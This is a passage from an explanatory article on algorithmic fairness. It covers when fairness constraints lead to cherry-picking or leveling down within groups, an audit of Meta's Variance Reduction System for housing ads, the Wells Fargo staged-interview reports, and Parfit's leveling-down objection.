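where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the quality of the decisions and $F$ is the statistic that the two groups are supposed to share. $\mathcal{E}$ can be accuracy, profit or anything else that never falls when $\rho$ or $\eta$ rises. The gap between the groups counts as a penalty here, but if its weight is large enough the result is the same as with a strict constraint.

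Theorem 7 assumes that $F$ never moves in the same direction in response to both numbers:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \eta} \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial \rho} \le 0$$

If so, at least one of the best solutions does not cherry-pick, for any groups and any objective. The proof starts with a best solution that cherry-picks in some group. By Theorem 6, other rules for that group have a higher $\rho$ and a higher $\eta$. Since $F$ doesn't rise with both, one of these rules improves the decisions without widening the gap, and so scores at least as well. Repeating the argument leads to a solution that can't be improved further, and by Theorem 6 that solution doesn't cherry-pick.

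Theorem 8 applies this to demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. We can write down the improvement directly in the running example. Suppose a rule accepts people in B at 0.2 while rejecting people at 0.4.

| Constraint | What the statistic depends on | A change that leaves the statistic alone | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\rho - \eta$ | Replace one person at 0.2 with one at 0.4 | $\rho$ and $\eta$ each rise by 0.2 |
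| Equal opportunity | $\rho$ only | Replace two people at 0.2 with one at 0.4 | Unqualified people accepted fall from 1.6 to 0.6 |
| Equal false positive rates | $\eta$ only | Replace three people at 0.2 with four at 0.4 | Qualified people accepted rise from 0.6 to 1.6 |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved that separate thresholds for each group are optimal under these constraints, but only for one kind of utility and only when the constraint must be met exactly. The newer result covers any sensible objective and any trade-off between quality and the size of the gap.

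The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the best solutions is free of cherry-picking. If the objective ignores one kind of error, a rule that cherry-picks can tie for the best score. The guarantee also depends on the optimizer having the true probabilities. If its estimates misrank people within a group, a threshold on those estimates will pass over better candidates for worse ones without anyone noticing.

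### Why precision is different

Precision rises when a rule accepts more qualified people, and it also rises when the rule rejects more unqualified ones. With $u$ as the number of unqualified people in the group,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho}{\rho + u - \eta}$$

The changes in the table above no longer work, because replacing weak candidates with better ones always raises precision. If B's precision has to come down to match A's, every such replacement pushes it back up. Favier and Calders use the term "strict evaluation metric" for a statistic, such as precision or overall accuracy, that rises with every improvement in prediction.

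Theorem 9 concerns statistics of this type, assuming that the population can be divided as finely as one likes and that the statistic takes different values for different threshold rules. Favier and Calders prove that, under these assumptions, the population can be split into two groups and an objective chosen so that every best solution cherry-picks.

Favier and Calders prove this by constructing a case. They split the population so that predictions are slightly better for one group than for the other, and give the first group a threshold rule. Several rules for the second group match it on the chosen statistic. Some of these lie inside the edge and therefore cherry-pick, and Favier and Calders build an objective that favors one of them. Finally, they make the second group very small, so that adjusting the first group's rule would worsen the score too much, and penalize the gap so heavily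 that the groups have to match.

Equal recall and equal false positive rates escape this result because each ignores one of the two numbers.

### Predictive parity in the running example

Suppose the university accepts 180 men (group A) with 80% precision and will not change those decisions. Among women (group B), it accepts the 60 women with a score of 0.9, so precision is 90% and has to fall by ten points to match the men's.

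Fifteen more people from the 0.4 band would be enough. Six of them should succeed, which gives 60 successes out of 75. Ten people from the 0.2 band would also be enough, since two should succeed and 56 out of 70 is 80% too. To choose between them, Favier and Calders use a score that counts successes and charges a cost $t$ for every admission:

$$\text{score} = \text{successes} - t \times \text{admissions}$$

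Without a constraint, the rule that maximizes this score accepts everyone whose probability of success is above $t$. Setting $t$ at 0.5 is equivalent to maximizing accuracy.

| Admitted from B | Admissions | Expected successes | Precision | Score if $t$ = 0.5 | Score if $t$ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people at 0.9 (no constraint) | 60 | 54 | 90% | 24 | 3 |
| The same 60, plus 15 at 0.4 | 75 | 60 | 80% | 22.5 | −3.75 |
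| The same 60, plus 10 at 0.2 | 70 | 56 | 80% | 21 | −3.5 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

When the objective is ordinary accuracy, the constraint works as its supporters would hope. The best solution gives B 15 more places, takes none from A, and lowers the expected number of correct decisions from 474 to 471. This would remain the most accurate solution even if the university could change its decisions about A.

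Admitting the 15 people from the 0.4 band instead of the 10 from the 0.2 band adds four successes and five admissions, which raises the score if $t$ is below 0.8. Above 0.8, cherry-picking scores better. This matches the condition in Favier and Calders' worked example, where $t$ must exceed the required precision.

But at that point, admitting no one from B scores even higher. Any selection of $n$ people with 80% precision scores $n(0.8 - t)$, so once $t$ exceeds 0.8, larger selections score lower. Selecting six people at 0.9 and one at 0.2 also gives 80% precision and scores −0.35, which is higher than either of the larger selections. A university would therefore admit only a token few women if it had to admit some, and none otherwise. Favier and Calders acknowledge that rejecting every woman is optimal for this score and say that other objectives might favor cherry-picking.

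The condition that $t$ exceeds 0.8 is odd. If a university subtracted 0.85 from its objective for every admission, it would accept only the 120 members of A at 0.9, because admitting the 60 at 0.6 would lower the total. A's precision would then be 90%, the same as B's, and the university would have nothing to adjust. More generally, a decision maker who applies the same $t$ to everyone and chooses freely in the larger group will have a precision above $t$ there. The example works only if the university keeps men's places whatever $t$ is and subtracts $t$ only for women, which fits the story but means that the objective already discriminated.

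Geometry also explains why maximizing this score never leads to selecting the ten people from the 0.2 band. Every selection from B with 80% precision contains four qualified people for each unqualified one, so these selections form a straight line on a plot of $\rho$ against $\eta$. The line runs from accepting no one to the selection of 75, with the selection of 70 in between. A score that adds up gains and losses is highest at one end of a line, unless all points on it tie. For a selection in the middle to score highest, the objective must be suitably curved, which is why the proof of Theorem 9 needs an objective designed for the purpose.

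### Accepting a group from the bottom up

Sometimes, however, the best-scoring solution is itself a cherry-picking rule, which picks worse candidates over better ones. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) shows when this happens under predictive parity. The paper's decision maker values members of both groups identically, so the result doesn't depend on the double standard in the university example.

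At a given precision, the score is proportional to the number of people accepted. If acceptances are profitable on average, the decision maker wants to accept as many people as the required precision allows. The way to maximize acceptances depends on the group's base rate.

If the required precision is above the base rate, the decision maker starts with the strongest candidates and works downward until precision falls to the required level, which gives an ordinary threshold. If the required precision is below the base rate, working downward can't reach it, because even accepting everyone gives a precision equal to the base rate. The largest selection then comes from starting with the weakest candidates and working upward until precision rises to the required level. This gives an upper threshold, which accepts everyone below it and rejects everyone above it. Baumann and colleagues describe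 this as an extreme form of unfairness within a group, since everyone accepted is less likely to be qualified than everyone rejected.

The running example needs two changes to show this. Suppose that B has 3,000 members instead of 300, with the same mix of scores, and that anyone with more than a 10% chance of success is worth accepting ($t$ = 0.1). Without a constraint, everyone gets in.

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Precision in A | Precision in B | Score |
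|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 300 | 3,000 | 56% | 38% | 978 |
| Best rule with equal precision and no cherry-picking | 300 | 1,500 | 56% | 56% | 828 |
| Best rule with equal precision | 196 | 3,000 | 38% | 38% | 895 |

To bring A down to 38%, the best rule accepts all 120 people at 0.2, all 60 at 0.6 and only 16 of the 120 at 0.9. The 104 it rejects are the most qualified members of A, the smaller group, and among the strongest applicants in either group. No one in B gains, because all of B was already getting in, so this is leveling down as well as cherry-picking.

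Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in a lending simulation where scores were spread smoothly across each group. A repaid loan earned the bank 7 and a default cost it 3, and the group with the higher base rate was a tenth the size of the other. The bank did best when both groups had a precision of 56%. This was below the smaller group's base rate, so the bank refused that group's best borrowers.

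When the same two groups were equal in size, the bank used ordinary thresholds for both, but the disadvantaged group faced the higher one. Baumann and colleagues think this is likely in practice. If a disadvantaged group's scores are spread similarly to the other group's, it tends to have lower precision under a single threshold, and raising its precision means accepting fewer of its members. Predictive parity can therefore hurt the group it was meant to protect even without cherry-picking. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the dissertation in which Baumann reprints the paper, raises the general question of whether constraints with such effects are appropriate.

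An upper threshold can be optimal only if the people accepted from one group are less likely to succeed than the average member of the other group, because the best shared precision always lies between the precisions that the two groups would have without the constraint. This cannot happen in the original running example, where precision is 80% and 90% and the base rates are 56% and 38%. The risk is greatest where accepting someone has little downside and nearly everyone is accepted, because precision is then close to the base rate. The diabetes example is like this, since most people in both groups should be screened.

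### Equalizing the errors among rejected people too

Northpointe's defense of COMPAS relied on equal false omission rates as well as equal precision, a combination researchers call "sufficiency". The false omission rate is the share of rejected people who are qualified.

Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rules under sufficiency treat people unfairly within every group but one. Suppose again that in the running example precision is 80% in both groups and $t$ is 0.5. The university rejects 120 members of A, of whom 24 are qualified, so A's false omission rate is 20%. In B it rejects 225 people, of whom 54 are qualified, so B's rate is 24%. It can't lower B's rate without changing B's precision, so it has to raise A's rate to match, by accepting about nine fewer people while keeping precision at 80%. Raising the threshold would increase precision. Rejecting nine of the 180 accepted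 members of A at random would keep it the same, but about six of those nine would have scores of 0.9, while most people with scores of 0.6 would still be accepted.

The theorem needs an exception, which the paper mentions just before the formal statement but doesn't include in it. At some level of precision, ordinary thresholds may happen to give both groups the same false omission rate. In the running example, this happens at a precision of about 82%. The university accepts everyone at 0.9 in both groups and uses a lottery to admit 46 of the 60 people at 0.6 in A and 12 of the 60 at 0.4 in B. The false omission rate is then 24% in each group, and no one loses a place to a weaker candidate from the same group. This is also the most accurate way to satisfy both constraints, so even sufficiency doesn't always lead to cherry-picking.

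### Is it common?

The abstract of the cake-cutting paper states that models optimized for both fairness and performance are "often forced to cherry-pick to some degree", but the theorems don't establish how often. Theorem 9 shows that for certain statistics, at least one combination of groups and objective forces cherry-picking. Favier and Calders are more careful in their conclusion. They claim that for a number of measures nobody can rule out cherry-picking in advance, and they deny that every fairness problem or every division of a population leads to it.

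Favier and Calders nevertheless expect it to arise fairly often, because the proof requires a minority with worse predictions than the majority, which is common when data about marginalized groups are so often poor. But the proof also requires an objective designed to prefer the cherry-picking rule, and they give no reason to think that such objectives are common. With ordinary costs and benefits, the upper threshold is the more realistic danger, though it also requires demanding conditions. Favier and Calders acknowledge that measuring the frequency would take almost perfect knowledge of each person's true probability of being qualified, so their expectation remains a conjecture.

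### What happens to the ranking inside each group

A related measure is how much a fairness method changes the order of people within a group. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) trained a small neural network on each of five datasets and applied seven fairness methods. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.

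A ranking can change without getting worse, so the table also gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen qualified person ranks above a randomly chosen unqualified one. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. These results are for the Adult income data.

| Method | Tau, women | Tau, men | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| Learning fair representations (re-encodes the data to hide sex) | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.501 | 0.508 |
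| Disparate impact remover (edits the data to weaken the influence of sex) | 0.726 | 0.761 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| Adversarial debiasing (trains against a second model that guesses sex) | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.843 |
| Meta fair classifier (optimizes for a chosen fairness measure) | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.789 | 0.816 |

All four methods reordered people considerably. The disparate impact remover was designed to preserve the order within each group, yet a tau of 0.726 means that it reversed the order of about 14% of pairs of women. But both it and adversarial debiasing slightly improved the order overall. The meta fair classifier made the order somewhat worse. Only the first method made it much worse, leaving it no better than chance within each sex.

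The usual figures would not have revealed this. That method reduced the gap in acceptance rates between men and women from 26 percentage points to half a point, with an accuracy of 76.6%. But it did so by accepting only 0.5% of people, when about 24% had high incomes, and rejecting everyone would have been 76% accurate.

On the COMPAS data, the method called learning fair representations lowered the AUC from 0.814 to 0.588 among African-American defendants and from 0.821 to 0.703 among other defendants, while the other three methods left the AUC within each group almost unchanged. On data about American law students, the meta fair classifier ranked students almost in reverse, with a tau of −0.87 for non-white students and −0.74 for white students. Goethals and colleagues take this as a sign of how random the effects can be, though such a strong reversal could also come from a software fault.

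The three remaining methods adjust finished decisions, not the scores, so their tau is 1 by construction. This is misleading for the equalized-odds method, because it changes decisions at random, regardless of score.

Some of the reshuffling may also be chance variation between training runs, which the published correlations don't separate out. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) cite earlier work by Long and colleagues showing that fairness methods can increase this variation, so that models that perform almost equally well disagree more about individuals.

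### When a new ranking is justified

Reranking people within a group can be the right thing to do if the original scores were unfair within that group. Goethals and colleagues give a simple example where the scores are unfair only between groups. Men and women with the same education deserve the same chance of being rated high earners, but discrimination lowers every woman's score by 10%. The women are still in the right order relative to each other, so a threshold of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women corrects the problem completely.

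They prove in general that separate thresholds can recover every optimal fair decision if and only if the biased scores keep people in the right order within each group. If discrimination affects some women more than others, for example because employers penalize mothers, the order among women is wrong, and a good correction has to change it. Accepting a woman with a lower recorded score over one with a higher score would then not be cherry-picking, because cherry-picking is defined by their real chances, not their recorded scores.

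Before choosing a method, developers can ask whether they believe the scores are wrong within groups. If they do, they should explain how and check that the new order is better. If they don't, they have no reason to use a method that reorders people within groups. Goethals and colleagues observe that many popular methods reorder people this way without assuming that the scores are biased within groups.

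Conversely, Favier and Calders warn that a model trained to be fair may produce scores that already rank weaker candidates above stronger ones. A developer who then applies a separate threshold to each group will appear to be accepting the best candidates, because only the distorted scores are available.

### Uneven errors inside groups

Dentcheva and Tian measured unfairness inside groups in another way, using an index that economists apply to income inequality. Each person receives a "benefit" of 0 if wrongly rejected, 1 if correctly classified and 2 if wrongly accepted. With $b_i$ as a person's benefit, $\mu$ as the average and $n$ as the number of people, the index is

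$$I = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

The measure of total inequality splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Dentcheva and Tian used the Adult data and census data about public health insurance to test several methods that impose fairness constraints during training. In every setting, every method increased inequality within groups compared with the same kind of classifier without a constraint.

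The increases were mostly small. On the insurance data, none exceeded 0.4%. On the Adult data with groups defined by sex, a method that enforced equalized odds raised the index by about 8%. Dentcheva and Tian's method, which penalizes high risk of error in any group instead of constraining the gap, lowered the index by 3% to 11%.

This is weak evidence about cherry-picking because the index counts errors of each kind, and those can become more uneven when a model gets worse at predicting, even if nobody chooses weak candidates over strong ones. A lower index isn't always an improvement either. In group B of the running example, the most accurate rule has an index of 0.140. Accepting all 300 people would reduce it to 0.045, because nearly two thirds of the group would be wrongly accepted, which gives each of them a benefit of 2.

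## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

The best-documented case in a working system is the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta has run on housing ads in the United States since January 2023. A legal settlement required Meta to build it, and an official reviewer has confirmed that it meets the settlement's targets. An independent audit found that the VRS also made ads reach fewer people.

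### The settlement

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an ad, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the complaint alleged that Meta's software used information related to sex and race to make these predictions. As a result, the people who saw a housing ad differed by sex and race from those eligible to see it.

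A court approved a settlement within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary. It stopped using a tool that aimed housing ads at people who resembled other users, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options directly related to protected characteristics. It also agreed to build a system to narrow the differences in who saw the ads. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, Austin (2022), Meta's vice president for civil rights, said the company would use the same method for job and credit ads, although the government's concerns were about housing.

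### How the settlement measures fairness

The settlement's measure counts impressions, and each showing of an ad to a user is one impression. A group's delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions. Its eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible users received on Meta in the previous 30 days. The "variance" of an ad, which is not the variance of ordinary statistics, is half the sum of the differences between these ratios:

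$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\right|$$

Meta calculates it once for men and women and once for four racial categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Meta doesn't know users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and Meta shows an apartment ad 400 times to men and 600 times to women. Each group's share of impressions differs from its eligible ratio by 0.1, and the variance is half the sum of these gaps, or 10%. At least that share of the ad's impressions, 100 out of 1,000, would have to move from women to men for the ad's delivery to match the eligible ratios. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), a letter to the court on behalf of both sides, calls the measure the Earth Mover's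 Distance. Dwork and colleagues used the same kind of distance to limit the gap between groups.

If the variance is zero, the ad makes up the same share of the ads each group sees. The requirement is therefore a form of demographic parity, applied to ad slots instead of people. People who spend more time on Facebook count for more in the baseline. If 500 men and 500 women are eligible, and in the past month each man saw 40 ads and each woman saw 60, the eligible ratio is 40% to 60%. An ad with 40% of its impressions going to men would then have zero variance.

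The settlement sets targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below 5% or 10% in a four-month period, rather than requiring low variance for every ad. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority of housing ads. It also shows the results that Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported for May to August 2024.

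| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculates variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplies for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It cannot see data on individual users, so it tests Meta's procedures on artificial data.

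Guidehouse's review has found some errors. Meta's calculation for January to April 2024 left out 30,063 housing ads that advertisers had also labeled with another category, such as credit or employment. Meta reported the omission itself, and VRS had still processed those ads. Guidehouse reported in June 2024 that adding them back reduced one of the racial coverage figures from 81.4% to 80.5%, just above the target of 80.1%.

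### How the system changes who sees an ad

Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Advertisers usually just set a budget, and Meta bids for them. VRS multiplies the bid by a number that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning.

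Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and its strongest rival has a total value of 0.27. For a man with an estimated action rate of 2%, the apartment ad has a total value of 0.25 and loses. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.29 and the ad wins. For a woman with an estimated action rate of 3%, the ad has a total value of 0.35 and wins, but if VRS multiplies the bid by 0.7, the total value falls to 0.26 and the ad loses. Both changes reduce the variance if the ad has been going mainly to women.

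A machine-learning model predicts whether raising or lowering the bid is more likely to reduce the variance, and so chooses the direction of the change. It receives the latest measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2023), who are Meta employees, present the system as a way to achieve more equitable outcomes. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) states the aim more narrowly, as bringing the demographics of the people who see an ad closer to those of its eligible audience. This narrower aim does not cover how many people see the ad.

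### Three gaps in the targets

The most thorough outside examination is by Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Before testing the system, they identified three ways a company could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

**Counting impressions instead of people.** If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, each group has half of the impressions. With equal eligible ratios, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men saw the ad. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, fixes this. Upturn (2025) repeated this criticism in an explainer for a wider audience.

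A platform measured on reach could still choose which members of a group see the ad. It could show the ad to the women most likely to want an apartment and the men least likely to want one, as in the subset targeting described earlier.

Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Since 19% of ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, a company could choose to leave its largest ads uncorrected. To see how much this would matter, Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions.

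| Ads exempted | Impressions exempted if the ads are the largest | Impressions exempted if the ads are random |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (limit of 10% for race) | 1.03 billion (78.9%) | 250 million (19%) |
| 39% (limit of 5% for race) | 1.19 billion (90.3%) | 517 million (39%) |

They used political ads because Meta publishes figures for them, and they assume that housing and job ads vary in size in a similar way. They present selective exemption as a hypothetical and do not allege that Meta does it. Meta's published coverage figures are slightly at odds with such a practice. In mid-2024, 85.5% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 83.8% of all those with at least 300, so the smaller ads missed it more often. But the 85.5% figure covers all ads above 1,000 impressions and could hide poor results for a few very large campaigns.

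Guidehouse could check this without new data, because Meta already gives it each ad's impression count and variance. Imana and colleagues recommend such a check and also suggest separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes.

**Allowing leveling down.** Variance depends only on each group's share of the impressions, so showing an ad less often to everyone does not change it. The apartment ad could reach zero variance in any of these ways.

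| Change | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Move 100 from women to men | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Add 200 for men | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0% |
| Remove 200 for women | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |
| Remove 100 for men and 300 for women | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0% |

The last change leaves both groups worse off but counts as a complete success. The coverage calculation excludes ads that end up with fewer than 300 impressions.

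### When would a platform prefer to level down?

Joachim Baumann, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues had already simulated this danger in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024). According to Imana and colleagues' summary, fairness rules in simplified ad markets can lead to leveling down unless the platform explicitly shares the cost of fairness. Another safeguard is to consider only solutions that do not reduce total impressions.

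The auction formula could give a platform a reason to equalize groups by withholding ads. Suppose an apartment ad usually beats its rivals narrowly among women, by 0.28 to 0.27, and loses heavily among men, by 0.15 to 0.27. Withholding it from a woman reduces total value by only 0.01, and Meta can still sell the slot to the rival. Showing it to a man reduces total value by 0.12, and somebody has to absorb that loss. A platform that wanted to lose as little value as possible would therefore withhold the ad from women. If the ad instead won easily among women and lost narrowly among men, the platform would lose less value by showing it to more men.

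The lender in the running example started with its least certain decisions for the same reason. But the lender lost accuracy whichever way it changed those decisions, while an ad platform can pass much of the cost to the advertiser. An advertiser with a fixed budget reaches fewer people when it pays more for each impression.

### The 36 paired experiments

To find out what VRS does in practice, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads on Meta and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. They used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. They ran each ad on three audiences to measure differences by race and three to measure differences by sex, making 36 pairs.

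The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's public voter records. Each audience contained 30,000 people, divided equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so for the race experiments they selected only Black voters in some regions and only white voters in others. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

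VRS did reduce variance. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

But with VRS, the ads' mean reach also fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Most of the cost increase follows from the lower reach, because reaching 9.82% fewer people on the same budget makes each person about 10.9% more expensive to reach.

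Imana and colleagues also examined who lost exposure, using the hair-product ad, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. They made three comparisons by race and three by sex. In four of the six, including all three by sex, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, one group's exposure fell substantially without a matching rise in the other's. The result in those four goes further than lowering the better-off group to the other's level, because the group that had been seeing the ad less often also lost exposure. The five image-recognition methods that lowered recall in both groups had a similar effect.

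The audit also tested Meta's voluntary use of VRS on job and credit ads. Without any label, 60–65% of the users who saw the hair-product ad were Black. Labeling it as a housing ad lowered the share to 43–44%, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. Labeling it as a job or credit ad lowered the share only to 55–60%, which left the variance above the 10% limit for housing. Meta has no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for these ads, and it appears to apply a looser standard to them. This result also comes from a single ad, though the result was the same for all three audiences.

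### How far can the audit be trusted?

None of the six ads was for housing. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers could not run one without the label for comparison. Instead, they labeled ads for other products as housing. Real apartment ads compete with different advertisers and may attract different people, and missing an ad for shampoo does little harm. The six comparisons are therefore evidence about how the system works, but they do not measure how many people missed out on a home.

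The two ads in each pair also went to different audiences, which kept them from competing with each other in the auctions. But it also exposed them to different outside competition, which could account for some of the difference in any single pair. Repeating each experiment on three audiences reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A third limitation affects the results on variance. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS. This is partly circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average. Meta could match only some of the uploaded names to real accounts, but the matched audiences provide a separate check. They were about 43% Black and 45% male, close to the estimated baselines of 42% and 45%, so the circularity probably did little harm. The results on reach and cost don't depend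 on the baseline.

Finally, the campaigns lasted only 24 hours, and VRS took a few hours to have any effect. An ad that runs for a month might lose more or less of its reach than these did.

After publication, Imana and colleagues corrected an error in the reach and cost figures for men and said it did not change their conclusions. The finding that VRS lowered average reach rests on 36 pairs and is fairly solid for small, brief campaigns. The finding that both groups lost rests on six comparisons with one ad and needs to be repeated with real housing ads.

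### A cheaper way to balance an audience

Showing ads more evenly might unavoidably reduce their reach. To test this, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 budget into four equal parts and ran separate $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used VRS, again in 36 pairs.

Splitting the budget reached more people than VRS did in the vast majority of comparisons for each group examined (Black users, white users, women and men). Since the total budget was the same, each person also cost less to reach. At least some of the reach lost under VRS in these tests was therefore not necessary for a more balanced audience.

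The comparison measured budget splitting against VRS, not against an ordinary ad, so it doesn't show that balance adds no cost. The researchers planned to compare variance too, but their published results for this experiment cover only reach and cost. They acknowledge that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. For example, if 1,000 impressions cost $10 for women and $15 for men, spending $10 on each group buys 1,000 impressions for women and 667 for men. If the eligible audience is half women and half men, the variance is 10%, which is the settlement's limit. Spending $8 on women and $12 on men would buy 800 impressions for each group.

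In this example, splitting the budget equally produces more impressions in total, but men get fewer than they would under exact equality. In the experiments, however, both men and women usually gained reach, so a looser standard of equality cannot fully explain why budget splitting did better.

Most advertisers could not copy the method, because they don't know the race or sex of their audience. The settlement also limits the targeting options Meta can offer them for housing ads. But Meta already estimates users' race for VRS and sells tools that divide a budget automatically, so it could split budgets for advertisers. This would be harder with many overlapping groups, since each would get only a small part of the money. Imana and colleagues do not propose budget splitting as a final solution, and they suggest that Meta could also bear some of the cost itself by changing how it calculates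 total value or sets prices for these ads.

### Meta's position and the end of the settlement

Meta has defended the system mainly by pointing to its compliance. In a December 2023 update to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), the company noted that a second reviewer's report had confirmed that VRS met the agreed standards. This is true, but it does not answer the audit, which also found that VRS reduced variance. The dispute is over whether lower variance is a good enough measure of access to housing ads. Guidehouse verifies coverage and receives no information about what advertisers pay, so its reports could not have revealed the rise in costs.

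The Justice Department is also partly responsible, because it agreed to targets that did not cover reach, cost or the total number of impressions. In January 2023 it called the settlement "groundbreaking" and said the agreement set a new standard for addressing discrimination through machine learning. The agreement and the court's oversight of Meta's ad delivery were set to end on June 27, 2026.

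### Interviews for jobs already filled

Even without software, people can meet a numerical requirement while defeating its purpose. Dwork and colleagues mentioned firms that interview enough minority candidates without looking for the strongest ones. In May 2022, *The New York Times* reported a more extreme case at the American bank Wells Fargo, whose policy was that at least half of the people interviewed for many well-paid jobs should come from underrepresented groups. Current and former employees told the newspaper that managers in the wealth management business had interviewed women and people of color for positions already promised to someone else.

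One of them, a former executive named Joe Bruno, said he lost his job after objecting to the practice. Wells Fargo disputed his account and said it did not tolerate the behavior the newspaper had described. In June 2022 the bank paused the policy to review it, and the *Times* reported that federal prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation. Shareholders also sued, alleging the bank had misled them about its efforts to hire a more diverse workforce. The employees' accounts do not establish how common the interviews were.

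If the accounts are accurate, the interviews failed in much the same way as repeated ad impressions can. Suppose a department interviews 50 minority candidates and 50 others, but holds 40 of the minority interviews after promising the jobs to someone else. Both groups get the same number of interviews, but only 10 minority candidates have any chance of being hired. Comparing how often interviews lead to offers would expose the difference, although a low rate for minority candidates could also come from bias in genuine interviews. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know when the manager made the decision, and a manager who stages interviews has good reason not to record that.

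## Can making one group worse off ever be justified?

An optimizer may equalize two groups by making one worse off without making the other better off. Whether this is ever acceptable depends partly on why equality matters, which philosophers and judges disagreed about long before the question came up in machine learning.

### The leveling-down objection

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two reasons for wanting people to be equally well off. "Telic" egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. "Deontic" egalitarians think we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, such as people's right to equal shares, and not because inequality makes an outcome worse.

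Parfit's objection is to the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, removing inequality must be an improvement in at least one way, no matter how it happens. Suppose half of a population is blind. Blinding the other half would help nobody, but it would make everyone equal. Telic egalitarians therefore have to accept that it would be better in one way, which many people find impossible to believe.

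Critics object that there would be nothing good about the result of blinding people, so it is not enough to reply that blinding them would be wrong. Telic egalitarians already agree that it would be wrong, because nearly all of them also care how well people live. Critics would likewise see nothing good in the result if a lender cut group A's acceptance rate from 60% to 20% and accepted no one new from group B.

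Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they can hold that an inequality gives us a reason to act only when acting would benefit the people who are worse off. But their view gives them no grounds to criticize inequalities for which nobody is responsible. Parfit imagines two populations that have never heard of each other, one at a level of 100 and the other at 200. A deontic egalitarian can't say it would be better if both were at 140, because nobody has done anything unjust.

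### Can an outcome be worse if it is worse for nobody?

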